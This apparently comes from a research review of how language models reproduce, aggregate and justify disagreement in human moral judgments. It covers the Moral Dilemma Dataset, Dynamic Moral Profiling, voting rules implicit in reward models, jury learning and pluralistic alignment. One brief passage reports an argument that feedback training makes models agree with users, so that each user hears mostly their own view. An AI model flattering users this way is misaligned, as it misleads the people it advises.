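The same thing happened with real opinions. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each of 100 survey questions as 100 different invented Americans. The total variation distance between its answers and the real survey was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model estimated the percentages directly. They also repeated some questions 50 times with the same invented person, and the answer never changed for 57% of these question-person pairs.

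Raising the temperature doesn't fix this. If the raw scores of two answers differ by $d$, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer at temperature $T$ are $e^{d/T}$ to 1. Jang and colleagues found differences of more than 14 for some targets. Producing a 70 to 30 split from a difference of 14 would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

Training probably explains much of the problem. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 whenever its verdict on the lie matches that of a randomly chosen person, and 60% of people accept the lie. If the model always says "acceptable", its average reward is 0.6. If it says "acceptable" only 60% of the time, to match the human split, its average reward is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. This kind of training therefore pushes the model towards always giving the majority's answer. Estimating the percentages doesn't have the same problem,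 because that question has one best answer.

Jang and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. For the OLMo-2 model, the average distance from the target distribution was 0.24 before any training to follow instructions, and it rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three successive stages of that training. The stages build on one another, so the experiment can't show how much each would contribute alone. The gap also appeared in a model trained only to imitate example answers, so rewards can't be the whole cause.

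Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models, which had learned only to continue text, with versions trained further as assistants. Using 59 survey questions about economics, they found that the base models were always better at emulation and the assistants were usually better at estimation. In the largest pair, the base model's distance was 0.274 for emulation, against 0.427 for the assistant, and 0.223 for estimation, against 0.185 (lower is better). Giving all four answers equal probability would score 0.271, so even the base model's emulation was no better than that on this measure. Its emulation did beat equal probabilities on Wasserstein distance, which counts near misses as smaller errors.

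Still, *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that models good at one of these two abilities tend to be good at the other, except for some models trained specifically on human behaviour. But a good estimate is weak evidence of what a model tells its users. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three models to predict the opinions of people in particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the answer a model estimated to be most common was not the one it was most likely to choose. A chatbot could correctly report that people split 60 to 40 over the lie and still tell every user that the lie was wrong.

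### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, applied repeated sampling to moral advice. They collected 22,451 posts and 684,360 direct replies from July to December 2024, from the same Reddit forum that supplied the Scruples anecdotes. They kept only the replies that said the post's author was or wasn't in the wrong, 98.6% of the total.

Models trained on Reddit might recognise the posts, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each one without the forum's typical language. They then prompted it three times to check whether each rewritten post still looked like it came from the forum, and kept the 7.2% that it never flagged. The final Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma, each with the commenter's reasons.

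The retelling also reduced flattery. With the original posts, models matched commenters well when over 90% supported the post's author, but much less well when over 90% blamed the author. After the retelling, they did about equally well in both cases. However, people and models were then judging different texts. In a check with 100 participants, readers of the two versions agreed on the basic facts 86–92% of the time. But commenters may also have reacted to an author's tone, which a neutral summary would remove.

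It's unclear how often commenters blamed the author. In the published paper, 63% of judgments blamed the author and 27% didn't, but Russo and colleagues' 2025 preprint reverses these figures. The preprint's version is more plausible, since Scruples commenters also blamed the author in a minority of judgments.

### What a gap of 25 points means

Russo and colleagues tested ten models, all released by early 2025, so their results don't describe current systems. They also tried giving the models invented ages and genders or profiles inferred from commenters' Reddit activity, and pooling several models' answers in a "council". The table shows the average gap in percentage points at temperature 1.

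| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Council of models | 22 |
| o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 23–25 |
| Profiles inferred from Reddit activity | 27 |
| Invented age and gender | 29 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku | 29–33 |
| Llama 3, Qwen 1.5, Mistral Large and DBRX | 31–34 |

The gap was small when people largely agreed and grew as they disagreed more. On the dilemmas that divided people most, it was about 30 points for the council and 34 for the GPT models. According to the preprint, models often gave the same verdict nearly every time on these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

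The paper doesn't compare these gaps with very simple predictions, but its design makes this easy to do. The researchers divided the dilemmas into five groups of almost equal size, according to the share of commenters who agreed with the majority. If the shares are spread evenly within each group, two predictors that ignore all detail would have these gaps:

| Size of the majority | Always predict an even split | Always predict unanimity for the majority |
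|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 5 | 45 |
| 60–70% | 15 | 35 |
| 70–80% | 25 | 25 |
| 80–90% | 35 | 15 |
| 90–100% | 45 | 5 |
| Average | 25 | 25 |

Seven of the ten models therefore did worse than someone who answered "50–50" to everything, and the council did only slightly better. The second column shows that any model that firmly takes the majority's side will have a larger gap when people disagree more. The pattern across the groups is good evidence that the models' answers varied too little, but it doesn't show that they understood divisive dilemmas less well than easy ones.

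### Sixty values from 3,783 expressions

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts. They used Kaleido to extract values from the explanations, which produced 3,783 different expressions. Many were very specific, such as the emotional well-being of someone called Michael. A program grouped them into 73 clusters, GPT-4o-mini named and tidied the clusters, and five student assistants revised the result. Four of the five settled on the same 60 values.

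Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' values and 5.5% of people's.

A difference this large is probably real, although the method may exaggerate it. Kaleido was trained on text that GPT-4 wrote, and it may extract more scattered values from informal comments than from a model's tidy prose. The clusters also overlapped heavily, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 1 means clear separation. "Welfare" and "well-being" are separate values in the final list, so someone who uses both words appears to have more diverse reasons than someone who repeats one.

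### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues then tried to make the models' verdicts more varied by giving them different values to apply. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, has four steps:

1. Calculate how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations. Call this distribution $G_0$.
2. For each topic $t$, obtain a distribution of values $G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0)$, where $\alpha$ controls how far a topic can depart from the overall pattern.
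3. For each human judgment of a dilemma, draw a profile of values from its topic's distribution. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Give the model the dilemma and one profile, tell it to judge entirely by that profile, and repeat with the other profiles.

If a value makes up 5.5% of mentions overall, its share would typically vary between topics by about 7 percentage points with $\alpha = 10$ and about 3 with $\alpha = 50$.

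The average gap fell from 22 points for the council to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 to 5. The models' reasons also became more varied, as the top ten values fell from 81.6% to 51.3% of the total. This added variety is less surprising because the prompts told the models which values to use.

There is reason to doubt the reported reduction in the gap. With about 32 judgments on each side, a model that had exactly the right probability for every dilemma would still have an average gap of about 8 points. On the most divided dilemmas, chance alone should produce a gap of at least 7 points, more than the reported 5. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. Some errors may have cancelled out when the researchers averaged the results.

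The role of $\alpha$ is also puzzling. The gap was 13.7 points with $\alpha = 5$, 8.0 with 10 and 11.6 with 20. A standard Dirichlet calculation would add each topic's counts to $\alpha G_0$. Even with 50 topics, each would have about a thousand explanations, so changing $\alpha$ from 10 to 20 should hardly matter. If the researchers instead drew each topic's distribution at random around $G_0$, $\alpha$ would matter, but the distributions would contain no information about the topics.

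The best evidence for the method comes from 300 dilemmas that the researchers hadn't used to build the list of values. The gap on these dilemmas fell from 24 points to 11, a 54.2% reduction. That is still a large gain, and it is a better guide than the headline figure because the paper describes no separate set of dilemmas for choosing $\alpha$.

Most users see only one answer, so the researchers also combined several profiles into a single explanation. In a test, 100 people rated these explanations as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 compared with 4.11 on a seven-point scale). Participants preferred the combined explanations overall in 51.6% of comparisons, which the paper calls a significant difference (p = 0.032). But with five comparisons per person, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about half the time even if participants had no preference.

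### What the profiles assume about people

The profiles come from people who read one English-language forum and chose to reply. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that these commenters probably reflect Western, Anglo-American norms. Using the profiles in a model that advises people elsewhere means assuming that their communities would mention the same values about as often.

The method also treats how often people mention a value as a measure of how much it matters to them. But commenters may leave out considerations that seem obvious, such as property in a story about theft, or choose the ones most likely to persuade the author.

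The method draws values from a topic's overall distribution, so no profile represents an actual person. If commenters who mention loyalty also tend to mention tradition, the profiles don't preserve that connection. Profiles also don't carry over from one dilemma to the next, so the method could match the human split on both the cousin's wedding and the brother's shoplifting without showing whether the same people object to both.

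The profiles don't indicate which verdict a value supports, either. In one example from the paper, someone asks whether it's okay not to pay for a brother's graduate school. One commenter says yes, citing the person's duty to their children, while another says no because family comes first. A profile that gives a high weight to "family" fits both views, so the model still has to determine which verdict that value supports. If its verdicts split 60 to 40, this may be because it applies the values as people do, or because varied prompts happen to produce varied answers.

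Varying the prompts can reduce the gap even if they contain no information about values. Jang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's distance from survey results by 21% by changing only the order of the answers, the wording of the question and the position of the invented person's description in the prompt. Variety alone probably doesn't explain Russo and colleagues' whole result, because they also tried profiles based on six broad moral foundations and found no improvement. A stronger test would give the models profiles of the same kind with the names of the 60 values shuffled.

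### The same verdict for different reasons

A model might match the human shares perfectly and still give different reasons for its verdicts. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues tested whether people and models agree on reasons as well as verdicts in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026). They chose 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. Three people judged each item, and the whole pool was only five annotators with a broadly Central European background.

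Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of items. For three of the five parts, people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists, and these reasons clearly differed. When judging whether an excuse was reasonable, people most often classed it as irrelevant to the duty (37.9% of their choices), while the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

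In one item, someone says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All the people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since the theft doesn't affect whether the driver owes the toll. Every model called it morally wrong. In this part, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, but the models rarely cited it.

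People often disagreed with one another about reasons too. Annotators could choose several principles for each everyday moral situation, and the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles two judges shared by the number chosen by at least one of them. The overlap averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model, so a model differed from a person only slightly more than another person did. The consistent shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence of a real difference between models and people. But each annotator supplied about a fifth of the human answers, so one person's habits could noticeably change the comparison.

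Machidon and colleagues compared the models with majority verdicts, but their point also applies to shares, because a share counts verdicts, not the reasons for them. Suppose six out of ten people accept the lie about the speech because it spares the friend's feelings, and a model accepts it 60% of the time because people are free to say what they like. The gap is zero, but if the friend then says she would rather hear the truth, the people may change their minds while the model's verdicts stay the same.

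Stated reasons are limited evidence. Machidon and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may not describe what caused its verdict, and the same can be true of people. A more direct test would be to change the details of a dilemma and check whether people and models change their verdicts in the same way.

### Training a model to reproduce the spread

Instead of varying the prompt, researchers can train a chatbot to give answers in the right proportions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes training that brings a model's answers closer to target probabilities listed in the prompt. On opinion questions, this worked better than the best prompting method. But because the model was given the probabilities, it did not learn to predict them.

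In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested whether training also helps on questions whose human answers the model hasn't seen. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 70% of 1,506 US opinion-poll questions, using cross-entropy with the share of people who gave each answer as the target. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's and the human distributions was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on new questions afterwards.

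Much of this improvement may come from making the model less certain. Jo also tried choosing a single temperature for all the questions, which teaches the model nothing about particular opinions. This reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of the improvement from training. The remaining reduction, from 0.17 to 0.13, is better evidence that the model learned which answers people prefer.

Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Its performance improved for nearly every combination, most of all when it trained on politics or COVID-19 and was tested on trust in institutions. This may be because opinions on different topics are related, as Jo suggests, but a model that had only become less certain would also tend to improve on every topic. Comparing these results with those of the single-temperature method would help distinguish the two explanations.

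Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo trained the same model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, with the answers of 100 people as the target. On new questions, the total variation distance fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. Training on the polls also made the model worse at general-knowledge questions. Training on *Family Feud* made it better at those questions but worse at creative writing. It cut short about a third of its stories and often told jokes without the punchline.

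None of these questions asked for a verdict on someone's conduct, so the study doesn't show whether the method would work for moral dilemmas. A researcher could test this directly with the Moral Dilemma Dataset by training a chatbot on the human shares for some dilemmas, sampling its verdicts on the rest, and checking whether it beat both a single well-chosen temperature and a constant answer of "50–50".

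## From many judgments to one answer

Even if a dataset keeps every dissenting judgment, a system that acts on it needs a rule for aggregating those judgments into one decision. A moderation system either blocks a post or leaves it up, and a chatbot gives each user one answer at a time, even if it perfectly reproduces the split in human judgments.

### One act, two groups

Suppose 100 people judge an act. Group A has 60 members, of whom 45 (75%) accept it. Group B has 40 members, of whom 8 (20%) accept it. The table shows the result of applying each of nine options to these judgments.

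| Option | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | 53 of 100 accept | Acceptable |
| Weighted average | 20% + (55% × A's weight) | Acceptable if A's weight is above about 0.55 |
| Equal weight per group | (75% + 20%) / 2 = 47.5% | Unacceptable |
| Protect the worst-served group | "Acceptable" satisfies 20% of B; "unacceptable" satisfies 25% of A | Unacceptable |
| Random draw in proportion | 53% chance of "acceptable" | Varies |
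| Chosen jury of 12 | Seven from A and five from B: 6.25 votes to accept on average. Six from each: 5.7 | Depends on one seat |
| Show several views | None needed | Both verdicts, perhaps with the shares |
| Follow the user's stated perspective | None needed | Depends on the user |
| Defer to a person | None needed | Depends on the person |

Counting people and weighting the groups equally give opposite verdicts, though both calculations are correct. Counting people gives everyone the same influence, but it lets the larger group win whenever its members mostly agree. Weighting the groups equally prevents this by giving each member of B 1.5 times the influence of each member of A.

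Equal weighting also makes the verdict depend on where the researcher draws the group boundaries. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody's opinion changes. If the researcher divides A into two groups of 30 with the same views, the equally weighted average rises from 47.5% to 56.7%, and the verdict changes to acceptable.

Splitting a group into identical halves doesn't change the answer from the rule that protects the worst-served group, but separating out a small group with firm views can. Suppose five members of A belong to a religious order and all five accept the act. If the order counts as its own group, calling the act unacceptable would satisfy none of its members, so the rule switches to "acceptable". If every person counts as a separate group, either verdict leaves somebody completely unsatisfied and the rule can't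 choose between them. The rule also assumes that losing is equally bad for everyone. If the act is a joke about B's religion, members of B may have much more at stake, which the percentages don't show.

A platform also has to choose a threshold for removing posts. If leaving up a post that someone objects to is three times as bad as removing a post that someone accepts, the platform should remove a post once more than 25% of people object. In this example 47% object, so the platform would remove the post even though most people accept it.

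### Drawing the answer at random

There is a case for settling a moral question by random draw, though it may seem irresponsible. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that fairness may be a reason not to give the same answer to a controversial question every time. Their field, social choice theory, is the mathematical study of collective decisions, and it includes many rules that output probabilities instead of a single winner.

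If the system always answers "acceptable", 75% of A and 20% of B agree with it. If it draws the answer in proportion to the votes, members of A agree 51.5% of the time on average and members of B 48.2%. With a fair coin, both figures would be 50%. Under a rule that protects the worst-served group, the coin would therefore rank above either fixed verdict, if the designers allow random answers.

The objection to random answers is that people expect a system to treat like cases alike. Two users who write the same post would have good reason to complain if the platform blocked only one, and someone asking a chatbot for advice could keep asking until it gave the answer they wanted. Random answers make more sense for simulating a survey than for enforcing a rule.

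### Rules that training applies by default

With two possible verdicts, the rules differ mainly in how they weight people. With three or more, the rules can give different answers even when everyone counts equally. Suppose a user confesses the lie about the speech to a chatbot. The chatbot can reassure the user that the lie was fine, advise telling the friend the truth, or suggest praising a part of the speech the user did like. These responses are invented, but the numbers below come from an example by Conitzer and colleagues.

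| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reassure | Truth | Praise a part |
| 4 | Reassure | Praise a part | Truth |
| 9 | Truth | Praise a part | Reassure |
| 4 | Praise a part | Reassure | Truth |
| 2 | Praise a part | Truth | Reassure |

Three well-known voting rules choose three different winners:

- **Borda count** gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. "Praise a part" wins with 25 points, against 24 for "truth" and 20 for "reassure".
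- **Instant runoff** removes the response with the fewest first choices, "praise a part". "Reassure" then beats "truth" by 12 votes to 11.
- **Ranked pairs** compares the responses two at a time. Here the majorities form a circle. "Reassure" beats "truth" 12–11, "truth" beats "praise a part" 13–10, and "praise a part" beats "reassure" 15–8. The rule drops the narrowest result, which leaves "truth" in first place.

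A better voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. Arrow's 1951 theorem applies to rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two, one person's preferences will always prevail.

Developers who never chose a voting rule may still be using one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, annotators compare pairs of responses. A reward model learns to give each response $y$ a score $r(y)$, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring $y$ to $z$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*,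 explain what happens when annotators disagree. At the best fit, each response's actual average win rate equals its predicted one:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big].$$

Here $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages over the responses that $y$ might be compared with. The left side is a form of the Borda count. The right side increases with $r(y)$, so the reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count.

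In the example, training would favour "praise a part", although 13 of the 23 people prefer "truth". Borda rewards answers that many people find tolerable, so it tends towards compromise, and critics say it also tends towards blandness.

If the developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, as many do, the rule changes to Copeland's. This rule counts how many pairwise contests each response wins. Each of the three responses wins one contest, so they tie. Discarding the minority's votes before training therefore changes which response the system favours.

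These results assume unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every response any score. Real reward models are trained on limited comparisons and can't fit every set of scores, so they match Borda only approximately. But they probably share one of its weaknesses, sensitivity to near-copies. If the chatbot also generates a paraphrase of "truth", and everyone considers the two versions tied, each version scores 35.5 points and "praise a part" scores 35, so the winner changes because one idea was worded in two ways.

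### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier that requires its operator to choose whose judgments count. An ordinary classifier for toxic comments learns from whichever annotators happened to label the data. With jury learning, the operator describes who should fill each of 12 seats, such as a conservative man or a Black woman, and the system predicts how such a jury would decide.

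The predictions come from an annotator model. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). It is an embedding model, with a vector for each annotator and others for characteristics such as gender, race and politics, and it uses a type of network designed for recommending things like films. For a new comment, the system takes three steps:

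1. It predicts the rating that every annotator in the dataset would give.
2. It fills each seat with a randomly chosen annotator who fits the description, and averages the 12 predicted ratings.
3. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the 100 averages. A median of 1 or more means "toxic".

The operator can also see how many of the juries reached a different verdict, which matters because people who fit the same description don't all agree. In the two-group example, a jury of six random members from each group would reject the act 44% of the time, accept it 28% of the time and tie 28% of the time. The median jury would be evenly divided, so the operator would also need a rule for ties.

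Averaging ratings and counting votes can give different verdicts. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and nine rate it 0, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic, although three quarters of the jury found nothing wrong with it. Some operators may want strong objections to count for more, but choosing how to combine ratings is also a choice about whose judgment prevails.

Operators can make the seats depend on the topic, for example by reserving six seats for women when a comment mentions #MeToo. They can also ask for a *counterfactual jury*, the jury closest to the current one that would reverse the verdict. If $p_k$ is the number of seats for group $k$, the system searches for new numbers $p^*_k$ that minimize $\sum_k (p_k - p^*_k)^2$ while filling all 12 seats and reversing the verdict. Going by the group averages, a jury of seven from A and five from B accepts the act, but moving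 one seat from A to B reverses the verdict, which gives the operator good reason not to treat it as settled.

The annotator model predicted individual ratings of new comments with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given people's demographic groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from knowing who the individual was. This makes assigning seats by demographic group a rather imprecise way to choose viewpoints.

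Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for a hypothetical platform, and analysed 16 of those juries. Compared with the dataset's annotators, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. On average, the juries' decisions differed from the ordinary classifier's in 13.6% of cases.

The 13.6% combines the effect of choosing different people with the effect of using a different model. The jury model was more accurate even when it predicted the average rating of the ten people who had labelled a comment (its error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the other model). Some decisions would therefore have changed even if the moderators had copied the dataset's mix of annotators. A fairer comparison would run the same model twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that match the dataset's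 mix.

Pairs of annotators also disagreed more often on the comments whose verdicts changed (46.4% of the time) than on the rest (37.2%). This fits the idea that juries matter most on contested comments. But contested comments also tend to be near the threshold, where almost any change to a classifier can reverse a decision.

Jury learning makes the choice of people visible, but a careless or prejudiced operator can still choose a bad jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a platform might use its jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that others can challenge it. Conitzer and colleagues discuss ways to take the choice away from the operator, such as selecting a representative group, as in a citizens' assembly, or letting the people affected by the system elect representatives.

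### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Unlike a content filter, a chatbot can describe several views or adopt one that the user names. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Each requires its own decision about whose views count.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | In the two-group example | What somebody must choose |
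|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers | Presents both verdicts | What counts as reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a given perspective | Answers as, say, a member of B would | Which perspectives to allow |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a reference population does | Answers "acceptable" 53% of the time | Which population to match |

A model with **Overton pluralism** responds to a question with all the reasonable answers, either as a list or in one combined response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it, so a popular answer can qualify without any evidence.

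The definition leaves open how large a significant swath must be and which population to measure it in. Suppose the eight members of B who accept the act do so for a religious reason that nobody in A shares. Their view is held by 8% of all the people and 20% of B. A 10% threshold would exclude it if the designers count everyone together, but include it if they count each group separately. Research offers little guidance. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that tested a kind of pluralism against a defined group of people. Only four of them tested Overton pluralism, all against a general population rather than particular countries or subgroups.

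**Steerable pluralism** means that the model's answer to question $x$, given an attribute $a$, faithfully reflects $a$. The attribute may be a value, a philosophical school or a group of people. A group often doesn't settle the answer as a philosophical school may, because its members can disagree. If the user asks for group B's perspective and the model answers only "unacceptable", it leaves out the fifth of B who disagree.

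A model can also change its answers to reflect a perspective without representing that perspective well. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether naming a group moves the model's answers closer to those of real members. Suppose 20% of group B accepts an act, while a model accepts it 53% of the time by default and never when answering as a member of B. Naming B narrows the gap from 33 to 20 percentage points, but the model now portrays B as unanimous.

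Correct verdicts may not be enough either. *Whose Alignment? (2026)* compares language models across organisations' decisions and reports that, in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's policy.

Following the user's stated perspective works best when the user wants to reason from a commitment they already hold, such as a religious rule about honesty, but it can easily turn into flattery. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on human feedback encourages models to agree with the user. A model might then present a wide range of views across its users while each user hears mostly their own. The user's perspective also carries less authority when the act affects someone else. A member of A who asks whether to play a joke on a member of B needs to know how B's members would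 take it, whatever A's members think.

**Distributional pluralism** means that a model is as likely to give each answer as the reference population is. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for uses such as simulating a population or testing a survey, but note that random variation is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They leave open which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

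Even after someone chooses the population, a model can match it well overall and still make large errors for groups within it. A model that accepts the act 53% of the time, whichever group it is asked to represent, matches the whole population perfectly but is 22 percentage points too low for A and 33 too high for B.

### Safety limits

Few developers would want a chatbot to present every view that people hold, including calls for violence, or to repeat a hateful opinion as often as the public expresses it. All three kinds of pluralism therefore need limits. According to Wu and Bodhwani, a limit removes answers from the set that an Overton-pluralistic model should present, rules out some perspectives that a user could otherwise request, and lowers the probability of some of a distributional model's answers.

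A limit can also change the outcome of a vote. Suppose ten of the 53 people who accept the act do so because they despise its victim, and the designers decide to disregard judgments based on contempt. The count becomes 43 to 47, and the majority verdict changes to "unacceptable". If all ten belong to A, the limit has removed a sixth of A's votes and none of B's.

That may be the right decision, but it is a moral judgment about which reasons deserve consideration, made by the designers before they counted any votes. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers report what a limit excludes, who set it, and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. In high-stakes settings, they suggest that both the limit and the aggregation rule may need to be justified through public participation or an institution. These are sensible minimum requirements, because readers can't tell from an overall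 pluralism score whether the designers excluded a view before testing.

### Deferring to a person

A system can also pass a case to a human moderator instead of deciding it. In an imagined example from Gordon and colleagues, a platform uses its jury classifier to choose which comments moderators review first. People can ask for context, notice ambiguity and explain their decisions, so deferring a close case is often better than deciding it automatically.

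Review by moderators doesn't remove the disagreement. If the moderators hold the same range of views as the 100 people, and each case goes to one moderator at random, an act like this one has a 53% chance of approval, so the platform has reintroduced the random draw. It can avoid this by giving moderators a shared policy or having several of them vote, but it must then choose the policy or the voting rule. It must also decide whether a post stays up while it waits for review.

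Identifying the close cases requires good data. Suppose the system defers whenever between 40% and 60% of annotators accept an act. If an act's true acceptance rate is 53%, the rate in a panel of eight random annotators will fall in that range only if the panel splits four to four, which happens 27% of the time. The system would decide the other 73% of such cases automatically, with too much confidence.

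### When the system can avoid choosing

If a system only has to report the disagreement, it doesn't need to pick a verdict. It can say that 53 of the 100 people accepted the act, including 75% of group A and 20% of group B, and leave the reader to decide what follows. The designers still choose whom to survey and which groups to show separately. But readers can see those choices and ask for different ones, which they couldn't do if the system reported only "acceptable".

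A platform can also let people choose for themselves when the choice affects only them. Members of B could hide jokes that members of A continue to see. This works for material that some readers find distasteful, but not for a post that reveals someone's home address, because hiding the post from their own screen doesn't protect the person it harms.

When a system has to act, the choice of rule matters only if plausible rules disagree. If 90% of group A and 70% of group B accept an act, every weighting of the two groups gives "acceptable", and so does a rule that protects the worst-served group. Designers can calculate the verdict under several rules, let the system act alone where the rules agree, and reserve human review for the rest. Wu and Bodhwani ask developers to state whether a system is estimating what people think or deliberately changing the balance, for example to give a minority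 more weight. Publishing the verdicts under several rules would also let outsiders see which decisions depended on the choice of rule.

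## Does keeping disagreement solve the ground-truth problem?

A platform that publishes its verdicts under several aggregation rules still has to decide whose judgments go into them. According to the *relocation argument*, methods that keep disagreement move the ground-truth problem to this decision without solving it:

1. Every distribution of moral judgments belongs to some population.
2. Choosing that population, the items people judge and the weight each person gets is a choice about values.
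3. Data about people's judgments can't settle that choice.
4. So anyone who uses a distribution to decide what is right, or what to do, still has to choose whose values count.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is close to true by definition, since shares are always shares of some population. "All of humanity" is also a population, and a debatable one, because it leaves out people who aren't born yet. The premise doesn't cover lists of values, which contain no shares, but a similar argument applies to these lists because somebody has to choose who or what writes them.

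The second premise needs a qualification. If a travel company wants to know whether Egyptian hosts mind an empty plate, the question fixes the population, and finding a good sample is a technical matter. Choosing the population becomes a value judgment when the shares of each answer will guide how a system treats people. Even a random sample of adults with one vote each assumes that everyone's judgment should count equally. There are good reasons for that view, but no survey result makes it right. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, likewise argue that deciding which populations to include and how to weight them takes policy choices as well as statistics. Choosing which questions to ask also involves values, since a dataset with no questions about prisoners or animals records no disagreement about how to treat them.

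One could challenge the third premise by asking people whose judgments should count, but the result can depend on who is asked. In a town with 1,000 residents and 400 people who only work there, 45% of the residents and 90% of the workers might think the workers should have a say in what counts as acceptable noise. If only residents vote, 55% are against including the workers. If everybody votes, 810 out of 1,400 (58%) are in favour. The researcher has to decide whether the workers count before using a survey to settle that question. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and a larger sample doesn't solve it.

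Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, bases a similar premise on David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by assuming a moral framework, for example that each person has a utility function, and using data only to fill in the numbers. Spizzirri answers that the assumption is itself a normative commitment, so the gap between "is" and "ought" has only moved. He also agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that there are no correct weights for values such as liberty and equality. The relocation argument doesn't need this stronger claim, because even if there is one right way to weigh the residents against the workers, a survey can't reveal it.

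With the second premise qualified, the conclusion holds, and keeping disagreement does not by itself solve the ground-truth problem. It preserves what people said and can make it easier to see who they were, but it doesn't explain why their judgments should guide anyone. Gold labels also require choosing a population, items and weights, so this is no reason to go back to them. Some choices may still be better than others, but they have to be defended with arguments rather than with the dataset.

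A list of values postpones the choice between them. Spizzirri points out that a system with several objectives must eventually pick one action, which takes an implicit weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision. But choosing doesn't always require measuring the values on a common scale. Someone who tells her friend the truth about the speech puts honesty first on this occasion without working out how much kindness it was worth.

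### Talat and colleagues against Delphi

Talat and colleagues made a related objection to the first version of the Delphi paper in 2021. Delphi's creators said it describes people's moral views. Talat and colleagues replied that a model that outputs moral judgments is normative whatever its data describe, because calling an action wrong means that people ought not to do it. They found signs of this in the paper, where three of Delphi's creators marked some outputs "approximately correct". One was advice that pregnant women should not drink coffee, although the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommends moderate consumption. If the aim were only to describe what crowdworkers think, the creators' own opinion of the advice wouldn't matter.

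Talat and colleagues also argue that averaging people's judgments can't replace debate. Slavery was once widely accepted in the United States, and views changed because people argued against it. A model that turns today's judgments into verdicts gives the majority authority without letting anyone answer back, which they call "populism without democracy". Such a model also obscures who is accountable. The crowdworkers didn't make the new judgment and can't control it, and the model isn't an agent that anyone can hold responsible.

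In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied by comparing Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions by country since 1981 without prescribing them. They say that treating the most common opinion as a norm for everybody would require additional arguments, which they don't offer, and they don't endorse using Delphi to make decisions for people. They also accept that leaving out some views is unavoidable, and their check against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights excludes the opinions of anyone who supports slavery.

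The comparison with the survey fails because of how Delphi words its answers. The survey's results are statements about people, such as the share in a country who think divorce is justifiable. Delphi answers users' questions about their own conduct with "it's wrong," without mentioning whose opinion that is.

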